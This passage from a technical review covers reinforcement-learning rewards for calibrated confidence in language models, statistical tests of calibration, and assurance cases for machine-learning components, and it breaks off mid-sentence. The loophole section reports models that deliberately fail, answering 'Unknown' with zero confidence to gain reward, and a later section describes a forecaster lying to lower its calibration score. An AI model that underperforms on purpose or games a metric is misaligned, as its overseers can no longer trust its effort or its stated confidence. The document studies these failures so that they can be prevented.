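After training on the right-or-wrong reward, the model stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for almost every answer. Its ECE was therefore close to its share of wrong answers, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell during training only because accuracy rose. On the others, accuracy barely changed and the ECE got worse.

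The reward with squared error removed most of the miscalibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On other datasets, an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy remained. The confidences also became informative on HotpotQA, where a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) after training on the right-or-wrong reward.

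Averages over datasets don't show that some good calibration scores are coincidences. On a set of common-sense questions, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the model that was confident about everything looked well calibrated.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the squared error lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Accuracy on the other subjects fell from 52.5% to 50.9%. In repeats of the HotpotQA experiment, the ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B.

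Models trained with the squared error also wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong before stating a confidence. The analysis improved calibration, but the reward mattered more. When the model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Which rewards have a loophole

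*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards give a model no incentive to fail deliberately. Let a right answer with confidence q receive the reward f(q) and a wrong one g(q). The paper's conditions are equivalent to the following.

1. At every q, q · f′(q) + (1 − q) · g′(q) = 0.
2. As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
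3. As q approaches 0, f is at least as large as g.

Together, the first two conditions make honesty optimal because the expected reward, p · f(q) + (1 − p) · g(q), rises until q reaches p and does not rise afterwards. An honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the reward gained by being right instead of wrong. This difference never decreases as confidence rises, so if it is nonnegative for confidence near 0, it is nonnegative at every confidence level.

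The reward of Damani and colleagues only just meets the condition, since f and g are both 0 at zero confidence. If the squared error is given double weight, f is −1 and g is 0 at zero confidence, and the expected reward with honest confidence is 2p² − p. A model then gets a higher expected reward by failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence whenever p is below 50%.

These conditions also cover a way of grading tests that discourages guessing. According to Tan and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that maximising correctness encourages guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, any guess with a chance of success is worth making. The paper's alternative sets a threshold t, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At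 a threshold of 75% the deduction is 3, so an answer scores 0.2 on average if it has an 80% chance of being right and −0.2 if it has a 70% chance.

Tan and colleagues prove that averaging this scheme over many thresholds, with any weights, produces a reward without a loophole. If threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the average equals the reward of Damani and colleagues. Training a model on that reward is therefore in effect training it on tests with many different thresholds, where it answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold.

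Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with different rewards to see whether models exploit the loopholes. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| R minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| R minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
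| R plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on hard questions, as expected if the model stops attempting the questions it is least likely to answer correctly. Some responses consisted only of "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with either of the rewards in the last two rows.

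However, a loophole does not always lead to failure. On an easier mathematics set, the logarithmic score lowered accuracy by only two to six points. Damani and colleagues also tried it on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, and saw no sign of deliberate failure, although many of the questions must have been below the 65% threshold. Training does not always find the higher reward that deliberate failure would earn.

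Closing the loophole does not guarantee good training either. One reward gives q, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It meets all three conditions and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. On easy DeepMath problems, the model trained with this reward was right 33% of the time, compared with 53% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

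### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. They compare the change to the model that would raise its accuracy on a question with the change that would bring its average confidence closer to that accuracy. They prove that these changes point in opposing directions if the model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. Such a model can lower its average confidence by giving confident responses less often, but this also lowers its accuracy because those responses are more often right.

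The proof treats accuracy, which confidence should match, as fixed, although the step changes it. Suppose half of a model's responses have 90% confidence and are right 60% of the time, and the other half have 70% confidence and are right 40% of the time. Average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 50%. Shifting a tenth of all responses from the first kind to the second lowers average confidence to 78% and accuracy to 48%. The gap is still 30 points, so calibration hasn't improved.

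If the target moves with the model and the calibration loss is the squared gap, the conflict disappears. Write φ for the confidence attached to a response. In the geometry that Ma and colleagues use, the two directions then agree or disagree according to the sign of

Var(R) − Cov(R, φ),

which is never negative because φ lies between 0 and 1. Raising accuracy is itself a way to reduce overconfidence. The conflict is therefore real for methods that hold the target fixed, but it is not a general property of the two goals.

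It also does not contradict the theorems of Damani and Tan and their colleagues, which describe the best possible policy (the model's way of choosing responses) and not the steps that lead to it. Two training goals can have the same best policy and still change a model in different ways before it reaches that policy.

Experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest a practical drawback. The team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured its stated confidence on five sets of competition and textbook problems.

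| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 88.0% | 40.0% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| R minus squared error | 90.2% | 32.8% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 90.2% | 41.6% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

When the researchers instead read the first model's confidence from its token probabilities, its average accuracy was 60.4%. The squared error thus lowers average accuracy by 0.9 or 3.9 points, depending on the comparison. Most of the drop comes from the hardest tests. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, it amounts to about two problems, but accuracy also fell from 32.0% to 26.7% on a set of programming problems.

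The form of the reward may explain this. At the same confidence q, a right answer gets 2q more reward than a wrong one, because 1 − (1 − q)² + q² = 2q. When the model is 10% confident, being right therefore adds only 0.2, compared with 1 under the right-or-wrong reward. The reward still favours accuracy, but only weakly on the problems that the model usually fails.

Ma and colleagues avoid this by splitting each response into two parts. The reward for correctness affects only the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence. The model answers each question eight times, and the target for its confidence in each answer combines the share of the eight answers that are right with whether that particular answer is right. Using the same targets without splitting the response lowered average accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and doubled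 the ECE to 0.258.

They prove that the resulting confidence is calibrated if the penalty is strictly proper, but they train with absolute error, which is not strictly proper, as Tan and colleagues also note. Suppose the mixture is half and half, and 70% of the answers in a group are right. The target is then 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart minimises its absolute error by always stating 85%, which is 15 points too high. The theorem therefore does not explain the low measured ECE.

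Damani and colleagues had tested a different kind of separation, first training a model on the right-or-wrong reward and then training only its analysis and confidence on the squared error. Compared with the joint reward, accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same, at 62.0%, but the ECE was 0.08 instead of 0.03. Ma and colleagues train both parts at the same time, and they got worse results when they did not train the confidence on the current model's own responses. Separation may therefore help mainly when the confidence can adjust as the model's accuracy changes.

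### Confidence in several answers at once

Rewarding a model for one right answer encourages it to drop plausible alternatives, which matters in medicine, for example, where several diagnoses may fit the symptoms. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. A right answer adds one point and each squared error subtracts at most a third of a point, so the model never gains by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

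They compared this model with one trained to give a single answer and a confidence. The table shows results for each model's top-ranked answer.

| Dataset | One answer: accuracy | One answer: ECE | Three answers: accuracy | Three answers: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 55% | 0.02 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 17% | 0.13 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming | 27% | 0.53 | 48% | 0.37 |

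In medicine, the three-answer model found more of the plausible diagnoses, but its first choice was less accurate. In programming, it was better on every measure shown, though still badly overconfident.

The HotpotQA result shows how training can fail to reach a reward's optimum. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time. Lower confidences would have earned a higher reward, but the model did not produce them often enough during training to learn this. Puri and colleagues leave better exploration to future work.

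### When the checker is wrong

The derivations also assume that R records whether the answer is right. If the checker makes mistakes, the best confidence is the probability that the checker will accept the answer. HotpotQA training accepts only an exact match with the reference text, so a model that answers "JFK" when the reference text is "John F. Kennedy" learns to be less confident in a correct answer. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers because checker errors can make training unstable.

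Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often use another language model as a judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a paper from the company FuturixAI, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is right. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and used its probabilities as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key.

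But the judge was not calibrated everywhere. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the judge's average probability was 28%, while only 17% of the answers were right. They did not train the model to state a confidence. If they had done so with this judge instead of the answer key, the best confidence to state would also have averaged 28%, so even a perfectly trained model would have been overconfident on these problems. The model's accuracy was also lower with the judge than with the answer key (74.1% versus 75.3%), although one training run per reward is too few to establish a difference of that size.

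This matters for leading models because their developers increasingly rely on such judges. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two large open models, describe rewards from language-model judges but give no information on whether the judges' scores are calibrated. The models trained in the experiments above have at most about eight billion parameters, so their ECE values cannot replace measurements of the much larger systems most people use.

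## Statistical tests of calibration and the data they need

The ECE values in the last two sections are estimates from finite test sets. Such estimates can be well above zero for a perfectly calibrated model and close to zero for a badly calibrated one. To address this, statisticians have developed corrections for chance, formal tests of calibration, and other measures that are easier to estimate. All of these need labelled cases, often many thousands, and most also need an assumption about what the miscalibration looks like.

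### The two errors of binning

A neural network rarely gives exactly the same probability twice, so analysts can't measure how often its predictions at one exact probability come true. They therefore estimate the expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping predictions with similar probabilities into bins, often 15.

Wide bins hide miscalibration because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. Suppose half of the forecasts in a bin are 72% for events that happen 62% of the time, and the other half are 78% for events that happen 88% of the time. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 75%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every forecast in it is off by ten points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, for any set of bins, if the model's outputs vary continuously, the binned error can be zero while the true root-mean-square error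 is at least 49 points, and more data would not reveal this error.

Narrow bins have the opposite fault, since they report noise as miscalibration. Suppose a model's forecasts all lie very close to 80% and every event really has an 80% chance, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If we sort 1,000 cases into 15 equal bins, each bin has about 67 cases, and its observed frequency has a standard error of

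√(0.8 × 0.2 / 67) ≈ 0.049.

The average size of a normally distributed error is 0.8 times its standard error, so the measured ECE is about 0.04. With 100,000 cases it is about 0.004. The true ECE is zero at both sample sizes, so a measured ECE of 0.04 on 1,000 such cases is no evidence of miscalibration.

### Subtracting the noise

The noise is easy to estimate for squared errors. In a bin with m cases and an observed frequency of r, chance adds about r(1 − r)/(m − 1) to the squared gap between forecast and frequency. The debiased estimate subtracts this amount from each bin's squared gap. In the example above, it subtracts about 0.0024, which is also the average squared gap, so the corrected estimate is zero on average. Without the correction, the estimate rises with the number of bins even for a perfectly calibrated model.

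Meteorologists introduced the correction, and Kumar and colleagues proved that it reduces the data needed. To estimate the squared error to within half its value, the uncorrected method needs a sample proportional to the number of bins, B, while the corrected one needs a sample proportional to √B. For 100 bins and a root-mean-square error of two percentage points, that is on the order of 250,000 data points without the correction and 25,000 with it, ignoring a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant.

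The correction does not account for errors that cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to held-out outcomes, and measured its error on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about two points, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that. They conclude that models recalibrated by Platt scaling or temperature scaling are less calibrated than earlier work reported. Although this experiment used Platt scaling, the argument about bins applies equally to temperature scaling because its outputs also vary continuously.

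Their remedy is to limit the number of possible outputs. After fitting the curve, they sort its outputs into bins with equal numbers of cases and replace each output with its bin's average. The final model has only one possible forecast for each bin, so averaging over a bin can't mask errors in different forecasts. With 1,000 recalibration cases from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, the model's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning, an older method that uses the observed frequency in each bin as the forecast. The coarser forecasts lose a little information. A developer who relies on the check also has to deploy the binned version.

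Noise also distorts confidence intervals. Analysts often compute them with the bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the test set. Resampling adds noise to what is already in the sample, and both sources make the uncorrected ECE overstate miscalibration. In the 80% example with 1,000 cases, a 90% bootstrap interval would typically run from about 0.04 to 0.07 and exclude the true value of zero. An interval around the debiased estimate avoids most of this problem, but it still describes only the binned error.

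### Miscalibration that no test can detect

No choice of bins gives an accurate estimate of calibration error for every model whose forecasts vary continuously. Suppose a model's forecasts are all slightly different and close to 50%. In one case, every event is a coin flip. In another, the far decimal places of the forecast determine the outcome without any pattern, so that it always rains after a forecast of 50.0137% and never after 50.0138%. A sample contains each forecast only once, so the outcomes look like coin flips in both cases. But the squared calibration error is 0 in the first case and about 0.25 in the second, so an estimate that behaves the same way in both must be wrong by at least about 0.125 in one of them.

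Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that if a model's possible forecasts include an interval around c, then for any estimator and any sample size there is a distribution for which the average estimate differs from the squared error by at least c(1 − c)/2.

A useful test therefore has to assume that the miscalibration is not so irregular. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the gap between observed frequency and forecast varies smoothly with the forecast, for example with a limit on its slope. It proves that some such limit is necessary, because continuity alone does not make miscalibration detectable.

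Their test computes the debiased error at several bin widths and compares each result with the values expected under perfect calibration. It rejects calibration if any result is too large. Wide bins can reveal broad errors with few cases, and narrow bins can reveal local ones. Because the test uses several widths, users don't need to know the smoothness in advance, but the smallest error it can detect is larger by a logarithmic factor. Lee and colleagues also prove that no test can do substantially better under their assumption. With two classes and a limited slope, the smallest error that a test can reliably detect shrinks as n^(−2/5), so halving it takes almost six times as many cases.

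### Comparing neighbouring forecasts

Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins with a measure called rankECE. They sort the cases by forecast, compute each case's error (the outcome minus the forecast), multiply it by the next case's error, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, the errors average zero and are independent, so the products also average zero. If events with forecasts near 80% happen only 70% of the time, neighbouring errors each average −0.10 and their product averages 0.01, which is the squared calibration error.

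On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of cases and V is the total amount by which the miscalibration rises and falls over the range of forecasts. In one of the paper's examples, the forecasts alternate between 20 points too low and 20 points too high across their range. With 25 cycles and 10,000 cases, rankECE averages at least 0.038, close to the true 0.04. A measure with ten bins could reach at most 0.016, even with unlimited data.

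The comparison also covered four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. Using ten bins gave accurate estimates of calibration error for two of the models but not for the other two, and using bins of about 20 cases overestimated the error for all four. The neighbour method was closer to the reference value for every model. However, the reference was itself a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews, so the comparison could not reveal miscalibration finer than the reference's bins.

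A formal test compares rankECE with its standard error under perfect calibration. Chatterjee and Barber give a version that is accurate for large samples and a more conservative one that limits false alarms to 5% at any sample size. For forecasts near 80%, the table uses their formulas to show how far the true frequency must be from the forecasts, in percentage points, for each test to detect the error about half the time.

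| Test | 1,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast against overall frequency | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Neighbour test, large-sample version | 9 | 3 |
| Neighbour test, cautious version | 15 | 4 |

The simple comparison of averages is much more sensitive to a steady error than the neighbour test, but it misses errors that cancel over the whole range, such as overconfidence at both ends. The neighbour test can detect those too, but this flexibility requires more data. Detecting an error half as large takes 16 times as many cases.

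Kernel tests follow the same idea but use every pair of cases and give more weight to pairs with similar forecasts. With 10,000 cases there are about 50 million pairs, and the usual version also needs resampling to set its threshold. In simulations by Chatterjee and Barber, the large-sample neighbour test detected miscalibration about as often as this kernel test and ran orders of magnitude faster. The main simulations used only one form of miscalibration, so detection rates could differ more for other forms. Kernel tests are clearly better suited to more than two classes, because they need only a measure of similarity between lists of probabilities, while the neighbour test has to sort the forecasts by a single number.

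### Measures that samples can check and measures that protect decisions

The smooth calibration error is much easier to estimate than the ECE. Finding the weights that define it is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In the 80% example, all the weights must be nearly equal, so the noise comes from one average over all the cases rather than from 15 separate bins. With 1,000 cases, the measured error is about 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the binned ECE.

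But a small smooth calibration error gives little protection to people who act on the forecasts. In the umbrella example of Hartline and colleagues, trusting the forecasts led to the wrong decision every day. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a conflict between two requirements for a calibration measure. It should be testable, meaning that one can tell from samples whether it is small, and actionable, meaning that a small value guarantees good decisions.

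The ECE is actionable, meaning that for a choice between two actions, it limits how much anyone could gain by reinterpreting the forecasts in any way. But Rossellini and colleagues prove that it is testable only for models with a limited set of outputs. If outcomes are noisy, any procedure that guarantees a low ECE for every distribution must usually return a model that, in most cases, gives one of at most n² different forecasts, where n is the sample size. A guarantee of this kind therefore requires rounding the forecasts, as Kumar and colleagues do in effect.

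Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error as a compromise. For every interval I of forecasts, it adds up the errors of the cases in the interval, and it takes the largest total as a share of all cases:

sup |E[(Y − f(X)) · 1(f(X) in I)]|,

where the indicator 1(·) is 1 for cases inside the interval and 0 for the rest. In the umbrella example, an interval that contains only the forecast of 50.01% has an error of 0.25, so this measure reveals the problem.

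The compromise works because most decisions depend on whether a forecast exceeds a threshold. If a false alarm has a loss of τ and a miss has a loss of 1 − τ, the average loss from acting on the forecasts exceeds that of the best rule that acts only above or only below a single threshold by at most twice the cutoff error. In the umbrella example, with both losses at 0.5, following the forecasts loses 0.5 a day and doing the opposite loses nothing, so the bound is almost exact. The guarantee does not cover other rules, such as taking an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. Rapidly alternating errors can therefore leave the cutoff error small and the ECE large. It seems reasonable to give up the guarantee for such rules in exchange for a measure that people can check.

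### When a measure rewards dishonest forecasts

A forecaster can sometimes lower the ECE by lying. Suppose a forecaster knows that Monday has a 50% chance of rain and that Tuesday will be dry. Honest forecasts of 50% and 0% give an ECE of 0.25 whether or not it rains on Monday, because the 50% forecast is off by 0.5 and covers half of the days. A dishonest forecaster says 50% again on Tuesday if it rained on Monday. One of the two days forecast at 50% was then wet, so the ECE is zero. If Monday was dry, the forecaster tells the truth and the ECE is 0.25. This strategy lowers the average ECE from 0.25 to 0.125.

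Proper losses do not reward this, since forecasting a 50% chance of rain on a day that is certain to be dry adds 0.25 to that day's squared loss. Hartline and colleagues mention a calibration measure, proposed by Haghtalab and others in 2024, under which honesty is approximately the best strategy. According to *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026), Qiao and Zhao later extended this work to measures designed for decisions.

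A trained network does not normally adjust its forecasts in response to its earlier results on the test, but developers who choose models by ECE can still favour the wrong one. For 100 events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, a model that predicts every true probability has a measured ECE of about 0.12 with ten equal bins, while one that always predicts 50% has about 0.04. The uninformative model scores better because all its cases fall into a single bin, which reduces the noise.

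Moskvichev and Sejdinovic show that the ECE and an earlier kernel measure depend on how a model's forecasts are distributed, which can distort rankings of models. Their alternative compares the distribution of outcomes given each forecast with the forecast itself. It ranked models more consistently in their experiments, but it is hard to use as a test because its values under perfect calibration are difficult to work out.

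### Subgroups and many classes

A model can have a low overall ECE and still be poorly calibrated for a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the cases and its forecasts are off by 20 percentage points, it adds only 0.4 points to the overall ECE. A random test set of 1,000 cases would include about 20 members of the group. Collecting 500 would take about 25,000 cases, unless the developer oversamples the group.

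Dividing the data also increases the noise in the measured ECE. If the 1,000 cases in the 80% example come equally from ten hospitals, each of a hospital's 15 bins has six or seven cases. The measured ECE at a typical hospital is then about 0.12, even though the model is perfectly calibrated at every hospital.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 100 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, about five groups will fail by chance. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, the threshold for each group must rise from about 2 standard errors to 3.5. Detecting the same error then requires about three times as many cases in each group.

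These data requirements limit how fine the groups can be. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic describe a range of conditions, from calibration over all inputs to calibration for each individual input. Data with a single outcome per input cannot confirm calibration for each individual input without further assumptions, for the same reason that the two worlds in the rain forecast example look identical.

Models with many classes raise a similar problem. The usual check covers only the top answer, but Kumar and colleagues also measure marginal calibration, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They cite work in which temperature scaling did better than a more flexible method on the top answer but worse on marginal calibration. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, an average of 50 per class, so there are few cases for checking forecasts of, say, 70% for any one class.

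Strong calibration, which requires the whole list of probabilities to match, needs the most data. If each probability is divided into m ranges, Lee and colleagues use m^(K − 1) bins for K classes, so ten classes and two ranges give 512 bins. Under the same limit on slope as before, the smallest detectable error for ten classes shrinks as n^(−2/13), so halving it takes about 90 times as much data instead of six.

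### Failing to reject calibration and confirming it

Most of the tests above take perfect calibration as the null hypothesis. Lee and colleagues warn that failing to reject this hypothesis does not establish it. Suppose events with forecasts near 80% happen only 75% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the large-sample neighbour test would detect this error about 17% of the time. A developer who wanted a model to pass would have a good chance of succeeding by testing it on few cases.

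Very large samples create the opposite problem. With ten million cases, the same test would detect an error of about 0.9 points half the time, although many users would not care about an error that small. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic point out that tests may end up rejecting every sufficiently sophisticated model.

To confirm calibration, a developer has to choose the largest acceptable error and show that the true error is below it. Rossellini and colleagues give a procedure for doing this with the cutoff error.

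1. Train a model on half of the data.
2. Compute its cutoff error on the other half.
3. Add a margin of (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√m, where m is the number of cases in that half and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small.
4. Keep the model if the total is below the acceptable error. Otherwise, use a constant forecast equal to the observed frequency.

The guarantee holds for any distribution and any training method, and a small sample now makes it harder for the model to pass. But the margin is large. For δ = 5%, it is 0.22 with 10,000 test cases, and confirming an error below 0.05 requires at least 200,000. The constant in the margin is conservative. In the 80% example, chance alone would produce a cutoff error of only about 0.006 with 10,000 cases, so a sharper analysis could probably reduce the required sample greatly.

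A developer who knows how people will use the forecasts can test calibration with far fewer cases. If a hospital acts only on forecasts close to 80%, 1,600 such cases are enough to estimate their true frequency to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, though they don't test the model's other forecasts.

Another check that needs few resources is to recalibrate the model and compare its loss on new cases before and after, as in the earlier check with temperature scaling. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration on separate data, then averaging the penalty for the difference between the original and recalibrated forecasts.

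The table compares what a pass means for each method. All of the methods also assume that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the model is used on. If that distribution shifts, a pass may no longer hold, which someone can check by repeating the test after release.

| Method | Further assumption | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE, uncorrected | Errors do not cancel within bins, and every bin has many cases | The average error in each bin is small |
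| Debiased binned error | The model has a limited set of outputs, or errors do not cancel within bins | The binned error is small after allowing for noise |
| Multi-scale test of Lee and colleagues | The miscalibration changes smoothly with the forecast | The sample shows no smooth miscalibration large enough to detect |
| Neighbour test | The miscalibration does not go up and down too often | The sample shows no miscalibration, though errors of several points can escape |
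| Kernel test | The kernel suits the kind of error present | The same as for the neighbour test, but with any number of classes |
| Smooth calibration error | None | The forecasts are close to calibrated ones, but decisions based on them may still be bad |
| Cutoff calibration error plus margin | None | With the stated confidence, no other single-threshold rule would do much better |
| Recalibration on fresh cases | The correction has the right form | The correction tried would not improve the forecasts noticeably |

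## Verification frameworks for machine-learning components

An engineer who builds a model into a car or a robot has to show that the whole system is safe enough, even if the model passes a statistical test on a sample. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions involved. They use the argument to turn a target for the system into a requirement for each component, such as an error rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence.

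### From a system target to a component requirement

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this process to an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. A team of experts first lists how each signal in the robot could go wrong (too late, wrong value, no value) and what would follow. For example, if the object recogniser mislabels a gas tank, the robot may come too close to it. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that, alone or together, cause an accident. Engineers can calculate the risk of the accident from the failure rates, or start from an acceptable risk and work out how often each component may fail.

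Suppose a self-driving car is allowed to drive past at most one stop sign in 50,000, and does so only when both its camera and its map miss the sign. If the map lacks 1% of signs and the two failures are independent, the camera can miss at most 0.2% of signs. But the failures may not be independent, because a temporary sign at a building site may be both absent from the map and hard to recognise. If the map lacks 10% of the signs that the camera misses, the camera can miss at most 0.02% of signs.

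Someone also has to decide what risk is acceptable. Dong and colleagues mention French railway law, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater robot, they suggest comparing it with the record of human divers and remote operators, but warn that data on that record may be lacking.

Safety standards set no failure probabilities for ordinary software, because the same input in the same state always produces the same output. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a failure probability still makes sense for a trained model, because the model very likely has undiscovered faults and engineers can estimate how often its inputs will trigger them.

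### A trigger or a number

An uncertainty estimate can support a verification argument by triggering a fallback, such as a human check or a slower speed. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a factory that inspects its products with a camera and sends uncertain cases to a human inspector. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave the factory with a defect. If 2% of products are defective and the model misses 5% of those, 10 in 10,000 would get through without this check. The uncertainty estimate therefore has to send more than nine tenths of the missed defects to the inspector, who must then catch them.

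This use depends only on how the estimates rank the products, so it does not require calibration. The engineer has to test how many errors fall below the threshold and how many good products fall above it.

The estimate can also enter the risk calculation directly. A car's planning software might multiply the probability that the road is blocked by the expected harm, and brake if the result is too high. If the stated probability is 0.1% and the true frequency is 1%, the calculated risk is ten times too low. Underestimating the probability is much more dangerous here than overestimating it.

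### How many cases a small error rate requires

Suppose an engineer wants to show that a model is wrong at most 0.1% of the time when it reports high confidence. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 error-free cases therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. One error raises the number of cases needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

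Only cases in the high-confidence class count. If 1% of inputs fall into that class, the engineer needs about 300,000 inputs to find 3,000 such cases, unless the engineer can collect them directly without making the sample less representative. The cases must also be independent, and 3,000 video frames of the same stop sign are closer to one case than to 3,000.

A model that only just meets the requirement will usually fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Using a larger sample and permitting a few errors lets good models pass more often, but it costs more.

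Kläs and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2% of signs without giving a warning. They assume 100,000 test images, all with stop signs. For 99.99% confidence that the detector meets the limit, it must miss fewer than 149 of these signs without a warning, even though 0.2% of 100,000 is 200.

They also allow for use outside the conditions that the test covers. A car tested in Germany may cross into France, or the authorities may change the design of the sign. Nobody can test all such conditions, so the researchers assume the worst, which is that the detector always fails in them. If p is the upper bound on the error rate from testing and s is the share of use outside the intended conditions, the total is at most

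p(1 − s) + s.

With s = 0.05%, the testing bound has to fall from 0.2% to 0.15%, which by the same calculation permits only about 105 misses. If s reaches 0.2%, no test result can meet the target. Kläs and colleagues say that s usually can't be estimated from statistics alone. They would also use past vehicle locations, the rate at which signs change, and deliberately pessimistic expert judgement. Because s grows with time, the argument stops being valid unless someone updates it.

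### Generalisation bounds in a hazard analysis

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose to obtain the component's error rate from learning theory. Their starting point is a bound of the form

true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model in the class H. The extra term f depends on the training data D and on how flexible the class is. The proposal has three steps.

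1. Prepare data from the intended domain and train a classifier.
2. Measure its errors in controlled experiments and calculate the bound.
3. If the bound is too high, add data, especially difficult cases and near misses, and start again. Otherwise, use the bound in the hazard analysis.

The final step compares the resulting risk of an accident with a tolerable hazard rate. Kaindl and Kramer consider this more ambitious than normal practice for car software, where developers rely on a rigorous process and do not estimate the probability of failure.

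The bound assumes that the training cases come from the same distribution as later ones. The third step may violate this assumption because, as the researchers acknowledge, adding hand-picked difficult cases changes the training distribution. Repeating the steps is also a problem because the loop stops at the first bound that looks good enough. If each round's bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of ten is wrong could be as high as 50%.

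The larger obstacle is the size of f. For a finite class of models, a standard form of f is √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), where |H| is the number of models and n is the number of training cases. A network with a million parameters that can each take two values belongs to a class of 2^1,000,000 models. With a million training cases, f is about 0.59, so the bound on the error is about 59% even if the network makes no errors on its training data. Newer bounds are tighter, but Kaindl and Kramer report that they still differ from the measured error by orders of magnitude. Kaindl and Kramer see a use for the bounds in choosing between models, because a model with a lower bound tends to have a lower error.

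The paper outlines a vision but reports no trial of it. The bound would also be an average over all inputs, so it could not be used to trigger a fallback in a particular situation. For such cases, the paper suggests classifiers that can decline to answer and an "applicability domain" outside which the system does not rely on the model.

### Reliability over an operational profile

Dong and colleagues estimate the probability that the next input will be misclassified, where the operational profile determines how likely each input is. They divide the possible inputs into small cells. If oᵢ is the probability that an input falls into cell i, and eᵢ is the error rate within that cell, the overall error rate is

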